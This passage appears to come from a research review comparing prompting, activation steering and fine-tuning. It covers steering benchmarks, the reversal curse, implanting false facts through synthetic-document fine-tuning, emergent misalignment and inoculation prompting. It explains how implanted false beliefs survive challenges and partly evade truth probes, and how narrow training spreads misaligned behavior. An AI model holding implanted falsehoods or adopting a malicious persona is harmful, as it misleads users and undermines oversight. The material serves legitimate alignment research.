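The closest competitor to the main prompt was A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating method that acts at every layer. At the strength with the best overall score, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with D at 0.11 and 0.12. It raised concept expression more than the main prompt did, but its D was also higher, so neither is better on both measures.

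To check how much the results depend on weighting the eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, with every set equally likely. In 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger, no method beat the main prompt on both effect and side effects. When they instead drew weights that concentrate on a few measures, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore do better with a steering method, and should look at those measures separately.

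After training in English, they also repeated part of the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For this part, they scored each answer by the harmonic mean of concept expression C, relevance I and fluency F, which is 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any of the three is zero. The share of the effect retained is the average gain in the four other languages divided by the gain in English. This is the stability ratio R, with language as the changing context.

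| Method | Concept gain in English, 2B | Relevance lost in English, 2B | Relevance lost in other languages, 2B | Effect retained, 2B | Effect retained, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fixed-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
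| HyperSteer (a second network writes the vector) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

For each point of concept expression gained in English, the 2B model lost 0.12 points of relevance with the main prompt, 0.37 with A-PSR and 0.84 with difference in means. These figures are the specificity ratio s with lost relevance as the only side effect.

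Difference in means lost more than half of its effect outside English because the answers became less relevant and less fluent. The loss of fluency grew from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in other languages, while concept expression rose by 0.31 in both. Most methods showed the same pattern to some degree. On the 9B model, difference in means retained 0.88 of its English effect, so its poor result partly reflects the smaller model. A weak method can also retain a high share of its effect. A linear probe kept 1.23 times its English effect on the 9B model, but that effect was only 0.21 points.

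### Why strong steering damages the output

Among methods with adjustable strength, side effects in SteerScope generally grew with the effect on the target. Xu and colleagues, who wrote steering and LoRA as one equation, analyze this as a trade-off between preference, which is how far the model leans toward the target, and utility, which is whether it can still produce a usable answer. For example, a model asked to review a restaurant has a positive preference if it praises the food, but low utility if it writes "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##".

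They measure both with a pair of reference answers to the same request, one that fits the target (A⁺) and one that fits its opposite (A⁻):

preference = log [P(A⁺) / P(A⁻)],

utility = log [u / (1 − u)], where u = P(A⁺) + P(A⁻).

Suppose a model gives the favorable review a probability of 0.03 and the unfavorable one 0.01 (real probabilities would be much smaller). The odds are 3 to 1 and u is 0.04. Strong steering might change the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001. The odds are now 9 to 1, but u has dropped to 0.01 because both reviews have become less likely. u is a rather narrow measure of utility, since a steered model that is more likely to write a different but good review also scores low.

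Their explanation for the loss is a hypothesis about geometry. Training leaves a model's activations in a limited region of the space of possible vectors, and the later layers have learned to decode only activations in or near that region. A small push keeps the activation close enough, and a large one moves it to a place the later layers can't handle. Xu and colleagues represent this with a factor V that is at most 1 and shrinks as the strength m moves away from some value m₀:

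V(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]^(−p).

L and p set how fast it shrinks. The two curves are then

preference = (αm + β)V(m) + b,

utility = β′V(m) + b′,

where α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the target and the other letters are constants.

With α = 2, L = 4, p = 1 and every other parameter except β′ at zero, the preference is 1.6 at m = 1, 2.0 at m = 2, 1.6 at m = 4 and 0.9 at m = 8. Over that range, V falls from 0.8 to 0.06, and utility falls with it. In this example, increasing m beyond 2 makes the text worse and produces less of the target.

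The formulas fitted the measured curves closely for steering, LoRA and direct weight changes, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters, because m₀, L and p differ for positive and negative steering. The fits also relate the curves to the strength m, not to any measured distance from the region. They support the shape of the trade-off better than they support the geometric explanation.

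Leaving the region also doesn't explain every side effect. Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering vectors slightly improved the 2B model's score on knowledge questions, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. They suggest that the steered concept and the tested ability overlap inside the model.

Such overlaps are common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering toward each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three open models. The effects were often asymmetric, so steering toward one behavior could strengthen a second, while steering toward the second weakened the first. Similarity between the two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. The asymmetry makes this less surprising, since the angle between two vectors is the same in either order. Another method could still predict the side effects,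 ranking them and forecasting their direction before the vector is applied.

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some entries within a single steering vector help with a task and others hurt, though ordinary steering moves them all together. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, steering all 128 entries raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 73.7%, while steering one entry alone raised it to 74.5%. Steering four helpful entries did better still, but adding two harmful ones erased that further gain. The researchers picked these entries after seeing the scores, which biases the results upward, but the automatic selection method they then built also beat whole-vector steering on their tasks. In SteerScope's open-ended test, however, that method barely changed concept expression. Getting a model to write about a new subject may require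 steering many more entries than changing its answer from "no" to "yes".

### What changed after AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, first put prompting ahead in a large comparison. They used the same two Gemma models, 500 concepts for each layer they tested, and the same harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency. Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.89 out of 2, LoRA 0.62 and difference in means 0.24. Features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.17. (A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.)

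Later methods have caught up with prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte report A-PSR scores of 0.87 on the smaller model and 1.12 on the larger, against 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting at the same layer. The improvement came from stronger expression of the concept, but relevance dropped noticeably on the smaller model. AxBench counts only relevance and fluency as side effects, so A-PSR can outscore prompting there without beating it on SteerScope's wider set of side effects.

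Much of the progress came from better ways of finding the vector. In Heyman and Vandeputte's results for the 9B model, adding a constant vector at layer 20 scored 0.32 when the vector was a difference in means and 0.90 when it was trained to reproduce the activations under a prompt. The operation, the layer and the number of adjustable values were the same in both cases.

Xu and colleagues found something similar with a training objective that raises preference while keeping both reference answers likely. On ten AxBench concepts, the 9B model scored 1.65 with a steering vector trained this way and 1.06 with difference in means. The same objective gave 1.64 for LoRA and 1.62 for direct weight changes, so on this test the training mattered much more than whether it changed activations or weights. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also improved the results of sparse autoencoders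 by using labeled data to select and describe the features, which brought their AxBench score close to LoRA's.

### General traits and required words

How well steering compares with prompting also depends on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called SteerEval, which covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of specificity. In the personality domain, for example, a general target is to express autonomy, a narrower one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored". For sentiment, the corresponding targets are enthusiasm, celebratory emphasis and the word "hooray".

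Each domain has eight targets at each level of specificity, with 70 training and 30 test questions per target. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer from 0 to 4 on matching the target, following the instruction and fluency, and the final score is again the harmonic mean of these ratings. On Gemma 2 9B, the score for difference in means fell from 2.76 for general traits to 0.07 for required words, according to the averages in the paper's text. (The paper's scores for the separate domains average 3.00 and 0.09.) The score for RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting scored near 3 at every level.

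Steering did about as well as prompting for general traits. Difference in means still averaged about 2.9 at the middle grain, so most of its loss came at the last step, when the answer had to include a required word. There it scored no better than the unsteered model, and raising the strength damaged the text without making the word appear. A likely reason is that "hooray" takes up only one or two tokens in an answer of perhaps a hundred, so it has little effect on an average over the whole answer. The resulting vector then pushes equally at every token instead of at the one place where the word has to appear.

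SteerEval calls the three grains "levels", after the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries the procedure out. SteerEval's levels instead describe how exactly the wanted output is specified. Each method intervenes in the same way at all three, by adding text or adding a vector, and producing the word "hooray" doesn't require acting on a lower part of the network than producing enthusiasm does. Steering's failure with required words therefore shows that a constant vector gives coarse control, not that producing such words requires changing the weights.

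### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviors of different kinds in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. The prompts only told the model who it was. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how well the answers showed the behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
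|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Recognizable types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A vector for Marie Curie may change the tone of an answer without making the model mention radium. Averaging over many questions may add to the problem, because facts that matter to only one of them largely cancel out. A prompt keeps her name in the text, where attention can use it to retrieve the facts each question needs. Steering also often did worse than prompting at writing in capitals, which requires no facts, though it reliably produced double spacing.

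Steering harmed the rest of the answer more than prompting did. Relevance averaged 44 under steering and about 80 under prompting, while coherence averaged 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting. These figures come from one layer of one small model, and a search over layers might have found better settings. Bas and Novak also checked whether the distance between positive and negative examples predicts how well a vector works. The correlation was −0.05, so a developer has to test a vector to learn how well it works.

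### The case for steering

Researchers can set a steering vector's strength to a number, such as 0.8 or 1.2. With a prompt, they can only approximate this through words such as "slightly" and "very", and nobody can be sure how much the effects of those words differ. LoRA also has the advantage of an adjustable numerical strength, although Yang and colleagues tested it at only one setting.

Adjustable steering strength is most useful to someone who knows how much damage is acceptable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) sets a limit on lost capability and looks for the largest behavioral gain within it, using a cautious estimate of the loss on each protected benchmark. The researchers fix the vector and strength before testing on new questions, so the test results can't influence the choice. They describe the outcome as an "operating frontier" rather than a universal control.

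Steering can also produce stronger effects than some prompts. In SteerScope's English test on the 2B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 points, while the two prompts raised it by 0.96 and 0.77. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised it by 1.41 points and the main prompt by 1.08, but the fixed sentence, which tells the model to bring in the concept whether or not it makes sense, raised it by 1.45. The fixed sentence also lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR, so steering's main advantage on the larger model was a smaller loss of relevance rather than a stronger effect.

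Steering can produce some behaviors that are hard to elicit by prompting. Bas and Novak's steering vector raised the score for hallucination, the invention of false information, by more than 60 points over prompting. Models are trained not to hallucinate, which may make them resist instructions to do so. Steering is therefore useful for studying such failures, but also dangerous because people can use it to cause them.

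The methods also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested four models on instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections. A prompt alone succeeded 62% to 86% of the time. Adding a single-layer PSR model raised this to 83% to 93%, but slightly reduced coherence on three of the models.

Trained steering needs data. When Yang and colleagues gave each method only 24 training examples per concept, A-PSR's overall gain on the 2B model was 0.63 points, compared with 0.79 for the main prompt, which needs no training examples.

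### Limits of the evidence

The models in these comparisons have between two and nine billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. On AxBench's layer-20 concepts, both methods scored higher on the larger model. Prompting rose from 0.73 on the 2B model to 1.08 on the 9B model, and difference in means rose from 0.18 to 0.32. Two sizes aren't enough to show whether the gap between them would widen or close in a much larger model.

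Other language models did most of the scoring. Wu and colleagues asked five people to rate 30 steered answers each and found a correlation of 0.58 between the automated judge and the people. The people agreed with one another no better, at 0.57, so the judge is about as reliable as a single human rater, which is not very reliable. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random errors but not a shared bias. Bas and Novak warn that a judge may reward a caricature of a trait because the trait is easier to detect.

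The choice of concepts probably favors prompting as well. In AxBench and SteerScope, each target starts as a written description. The main prompt gives the model that description in another form, and the judge scores the answer against the same description. A steering vector has to be learned from examples. The results might differ for a target that people recognize but can't easily describe, such as the rhythm of one author's sentences.

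None of these benchmarks includes ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Researchers who edit weights usually look for side effects in facts close to the edited one, as Fang and colleagues did, so their scores can't be compared with SteerScope's to decide whether an edit or a prompt does less harm.

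## Which changes carry over to new situations?

Suppose a developer has changed a model so that it answers "450°F" when someone asks how hot the oven should be for a cake. The change may carry over to new wordings of the question, such as "What should I set the dial to?" It may also carry over to consequences, so that the model designs a smart oven with a 450°F cake setting. And it may affect behavior unrelated to ovens, for example by making the model less reliable about other facts. Researchers call all three generalization, but a developer usually wants only the first two.

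By Woodward's standards, an effect is more stable if it holds across wordings and consequences, and less specific if it reaches unrelated behavior. Which behavior counts as unrelated depends on the content of the change. Suppose an intervention makes a model say that cakes bake at 450°F, but the model then writes a recipe that sets the oven to 350°F. A test that counts recipes as unrelated behavior would give the intervention a perfect score for specificity, even though the intervention made the model inconsistent.

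Changes carry over more easily to new wordings than to their consequences. Most of MEMIT's edits survived paraphrased questions, and a good prompt kept nearly all of its effect in other languages. The methods differ much more in whether the model also follows through on what a change implies.

### The reversal curse

A language model that trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can usually say who Daphne Barrington is. Asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", it usually fails. (Both are invented.) Lukas Berglund and others named this failure the reversal curse. The training loss helps to explain it. When the name A comes before the description B, the loss is

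L = −log P(A) − log P(B | A).

Training on sentences that give a name (A) and then a description (B) raises P(B | A), the probability of the description given the name. The reverse question, which name fits the description, depends on P(A | B), which doesn't appear in the loss. A perfect reasoner who learned one probability could work out the other with Bayes' rule, P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B), but nothing in the training forces a model's weights to obey the rule.

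In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either by fine-tuning or by prompting. One of their datasets was Berglund's set of invented celebrities. In its 3,600 training examples, some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, while other celebrities appeared in both orders, in separate examples. The test gave the description of someone from the name-first group and four names to choose from.

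The model almost always chose the correct name when the training examples were in its prompt, but almost never did after fine-tuning on them, even though random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. It had learned that certain names come after descriptions, those of celebrities it had seen both before and after their descriptions, and it favored these names regardless of the description. Order matters less in a prompt, probably because attention can retrieve the name from anywhere in the text.

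Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms about invented things. For example, the model should infer that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The training set contained 69 such examples, each asking the model to choose among six conclusions. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word association alone leads to some of the valid conclusions. The model did much better with the premises in its prompt.

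Prompting did not always do better than fine-tuning. Its advantage was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense made the prompted model much worse. In a larger invented world with 110 categories, fine-tuning by itself beat chance on reversals, perhaps because other documents contained indirect evidence for the answer. For example, if a model has read that birds include eagles, reading elsewhere that eagles have wings may help it to say that an eagle is a bird. With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including syllogisms.

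The researchers largely closed the gap between fine-tuning and prompting by having a model do the reasoning before training. They put the training set in a model's prompt and had it write out rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test, and better on many of the other tests. The added text contained no new information about the invented world. The reversals were already implicit in the original sentences, but writing them out meant the model had to predict them during training.

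A different training objective can also teach reversals. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied two such objectives in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Masked language modeling hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to restore them from the words on both sides. The other objective keeps ordinary next-token prediction but puts a copy of the sentence with blanks before the full sentence, so the model learns to fill in the blanks. Both sometimes hide the name and leave the description visible. Most facts appeared in both directions in training, and the test used facts that had appeared only forwards.

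| Dataset | Masked language modeling | Next-token prediction with blanks | Either one, if training never hides the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token prediction stayed near 0% throughout. The last two rows don't compare the objectives fairly, because the two columns come from different pretrained models. The right-hand column shows that a model learns to produce the name from the description only if it sometimes has to do so during training.

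Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model stores a fact and its reverse as one fact that it can read in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations in the feed-forward networks at the point where the model supplies its answer, and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They then subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original. If the models had a general way of reversing facts, these differences should have something in common. With the fill-in-the-blanks objective, a linear classifier couldn't tell them from the differences between unrelated facts, while with masked language modeling, it mostly confused them with the differences between two facts about the same thing.

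The models most likely store the two directions as separate entries, although a linear test could have missed a nonlinear link between them. If the entries are separate, these objectives fix the reversal curse in much the same way as Lampinen and colleagues' extra sentences, by teaching the second direction as well as the first.

### How deeply does a model believe an implanted fact?

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes this approach much further by training the model on documents, such as textbook chapters and news articles, that take a claim for granted and describe many of its consequences. Slocum and colleagues compared it with prompting and AlphaEdit on 24 false facts, which they implanted in Llama 3.3 70B one at a time and sorted by how badly each conflicts with the model's existing knowledge.

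| Grade | Number of facts | Example | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one recent event |
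| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | None, because the training data ends earlier |

They call what they measured belief depth. By their definition, a model believes a fact deeply if it uses the fact in distantly related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally like ordinary knowledge. The definition covers only behavior and activations, so it leaves open whether a model has beliefs in the way people do.

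For the cake fact, which the researchers class as egregious, the distant tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The maintenance estimate depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompted models and models trained on documents both readily used the false facts, except the egregious ones. The effect sometimes reached remote topics, as when a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

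AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, even with more edits for each claim, although nearly all of its edits had succeeded in Fang and colleagues' own experiments. One difference is that a model can answer a question about the edited fact itself from a single new association, while a maintenance budget requires it to connect the fact to others. Slocum and colleagues also used the method to implant whole stories, a harder task than its designers had set. They found that an edited model often picked up one aspect of a story without the rest.

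A model could get credit for using a fact that barely affected its estimate, because the judge considered the reasoning as well as the final answer. In one of the subtle facts, traders unconsciously favor prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. When asked for the tuition income of graduate programs in psychology and finance, the prompted and edited models both estimated about $23 million. Only the prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect, as a reason for growing interest in such programs.

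Models trained on 40,000 varied documents did much better on indirect questions than models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description. On direct questions, the two did about equally well.

### Beliefs under challenge

Prompted and trained models differed most when somebody disputed the false claim. In one test, a system prompt told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet debated the model, arguing against the claim for four turns.

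The prompted models often abandoned the false claims in their prompts. One had a system prompt stating that the Kansas amendment had passed, but when told to rely on common sense, it correctly answered that voters had rejected it. The edited model also gave the true result. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, and in the debate it defended this result with further details from its training documents.

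Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken trained beliefs either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen 3 32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Implanted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

Egregious facts were the exception. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. These facts also needed more varied training data. Belief in one of them, a supposed convention among programmers, fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once, with the same amount of training.

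Training worked better when the original model already assigned a higher probability to the false option in a multiple-choice question, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

To check whether the trained models were only pretending, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on ordinary questions, but its score dropped when it had to scrutinize its reasoning and when a false answer would have caused real harm. The trained models kept to their claims more often in both situations, at least for the less absurd facts. This makes simple pretending an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out subtler kinds of role-play.

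The tests were probably harder on prompting than on training. An instruction to answer from common sense directly contradicts an earlier instruction in the same prompt to accept a false claim, but it contradicts training only indirectly. Trained beliefs are stable under argument but much less stable when the prompt supplies apparent evidence. In a simulated task, belief in the implanted facts dropped substantially when a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. For most kinds of fact, a search result supporting the falsehood moved the original model about as far in the other direction.

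### What the activations show

Behavior might mislead, so Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' activations. They trained a linear classifier, which they call a truth probe, on activations from 200 statements that put things into broad categories, some correctly (a certain airline is a company) and some incorrectly (the same airline is a plant). They then applied the probe to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

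Prompted and trained facts both usually passed the probe's test, apart from the egregious ones. This casts doubt on the idea that the probe detects deep belief, because when challenged, models often abandoned the prompted facts that had passed. The probe may detect what the model is treating as true at the moment, which a prompt can change.

In a stricter version, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Without the implanted truths, the probe could have succeeded just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

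The stricter probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the trained facts about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. No linear test of this kind could tell those facts from ordinary knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues take a high error rate as a sign of genuine belief, but a low one doesn't prove disbelief. They found that the stricter probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal or surprising something is. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected the documents' style. A model could also represent a fact as surprising and still treat it as true.

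### Why the two studies don't conflict

Lampinen and colleagues found that language models generalize better from information in a prompt than from plain fine-tuning on it, while Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning implants deeper beliefs than prompts do. The results are compatible because the studies used different training data, tested different kinds of fact and measured success differently.

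In the plain version of Lampinen and colleagues' training, the tested celebrities appeared in only one order. Synthetic documents are more like their enlarged training set, and training on that set matched or beat prompting. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of a single description, the models could answer direct questions but did worse on indirect ones, similar to the result of plain fine-tuning.

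The facts also differ in how much the model learned about them in training. Models learn nothing about femp and glon, so a prompt about them only has to supply information. A prompt about the Kansas amendment has to override what the model learned from news reports, which is still in the weights when somebody questions the claim.

Lampinen and colleagues score a model on whether it draws the right conclusion from the facts it received, and they never ask it to doubt those facts. The most similar tests in the other study are the distant tasks, where prompting also did well. Prompting fell behind only when the model had to defend the claim.

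To test this account, researchers could write varied documents about the invented celebrities, train a model on them, ask it the reversed questions and then dispute its answers. If the account is right, the trained model should handle reversals about as well as a prompted one. The prompted model should also back down less often than it did over Kansas, because it would have no contrary knowledge.

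### Training a model to believe its prompt

Changing a model's weights through further training can also change how it treats a fact in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the relevant fact. They then used the tag to present false facts that the model had never trained on. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source.

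The original model met this standard on simple questions 9% of the time. When it went along with a tagged fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 to 86%. On questions about consequences, the trained model used most kinds of tagged fact nearly as often as a model trained separately on each one, but it gave in more easily when a user twice insisted it was wrong.

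Sutradhar and Roger raised the rate further by rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag. But their measure of belief depended partly on whether the model mentioned the tag, so the increase might only show that it had learned not to. They therefore used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point toward. When the original model processed a false claim from the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true statements. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally marking the claim as false, though Sutradhar and Roger caution that it may be harder to instill beliefs in more capable models.

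So the contrast between prompts and weights is partly one between ways of training. The tagged fact is still only text in a prompt, but training changed how strongly the model relies on such text, which is a property of the weights.

### When narrow training changes behavior in general

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread too far. In the mildest cases, the model keeps returning to the subject of its training. Slocum and colleagues describe a model that learned a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and brought up the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and tagging the documents made such mentions much rarer, but the model still mentioned its subject somewhat more than it had before fine-tuning.

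Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts and made-up names such as the Ondari River. Models each trained on a single false fact had lost some of their ability to tell the difference, whereas the model trained to believe its tag kept most of it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

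The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and others discovered by accident and reported in 2025. AI researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims or shows values that its developers didn't intend. Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws, and it began to behave badly on questions unrelated to programming. In a control experiment, they trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehavior disappeared.

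*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two training sets contained nearly identical code but implied different intentions. "The model trained on insecure code" is too broad a description of the cause, because it fits both cases and only one had the effect. "The model trained on code that seemed to come from someone with bad intentions" is more proportional.

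Framing had a similar effect on false facts. Slocum and colleagues labeled each synthetic training document as fake, but the models still learned to treat all but the egregious claims as true. When the training data was instead conversations with an instruction to pretend that a claim was true, the models didn't treat it as true afterwards. In both studies, what carried over depended on the role that the training text gave the model, which developers can use to keep a change from spreading to situations where they don't want it.

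A small change to the weights can have a broad effect. Emergent misalignment occurs across model families and sizes, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and even a rank-one LoRA update can produce it. Such an update shifts a layer's output along the same line for every input it affects. If that line separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and the update affects most inputs to some degree, it can change behavior broadly.

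### Why misbehavior spreads

Betley and others suggested that the model had learned a malicious persona from the insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes how later researchers made this idea more precise. One group computed a "persona vector" by subtracting a model's activations under a kind system prompt from its activations under an evil one. Narrow fine-tuning on bad data shifted the model along such vectors. Another argument is that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

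The strongest evidence for the persona explanation comes from experiments that add or remove the supposed cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that bad data from four unrelated fields acted on the same small set of directions, which already existed in the model before fine-tuning. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, one can remove them from an activation h by computing

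h' = h − UUᵀh,

which deletes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone. Doing this throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same directions to a model with no fine-tuning produced misalignment that grew with the strength, up to 45.4%.

Removing the directions from the weight gradient left the rate at 26.6%, a very different result from removing them from the activations. One possible reason is that training could still change the weights in other ways that moved the activations into the subspace.

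Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also trace the breadth of the misalignment to the model's state before fine-tuning. The model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in overlapping directions, and the shifts were more alike where the original activations overlapped more. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

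These results fit an account in which training strengthens something the model already has, and the effect appears wherever the model would use it. The variety of the data also matters. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made broad misalignment worse, and in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, varied documents made false beliefs spread further. A developer who varies the training data to make a lesson generalize may therefore also help its unwanted parts spread.

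Researchers still disagree about why misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that work on personas relies on subjectively defined manipulations of activations. It asks instead whether the spread is surprising, given how similar the data are when measured with the original model.

The percentages are also less reliable than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehavior separately and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, so researchers can distinguish the effects of the harmful content from those of narrow fine-tuning in general.

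## Can an intervention at one level shape what is learned at another?

As the experiments with insecure code showed, the text around a training example can change what a model learns from it. Developers can use this effect deliberately by adding a prompt or a steering vector during fine-tuning and removing it before deployment. The prompt that best keeps a model from picking up a trait is usually an instruction to show that trait.

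### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked on this idea at the same time and published it in October 2025, each in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. The method is for training data that teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment shows the steps:

1. Start with the data. Here they were math problems with correct answers, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose the developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish.
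2. Put an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait in front of every example: "You always speak in Spanish." The answers stay as they are.
3. Fine-tune as usual.
4. Remove the instruction and use the model normally.

Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish and to use capitals, and it did both even on requests unrelated to math. With the instruction, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. An instruction to capitalize had the opposite result. However, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals, though this didn't happen with the smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

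In a second experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers put the instruction to speak Spanish in front of the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

The same method works against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training. Tan and colleagues used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in a task's scoring, and odd tastes in art, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence greatly reduced misalignment with all three, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar effect in three models with 6.9 billion weights. A strong inoculation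 prompt cut their rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

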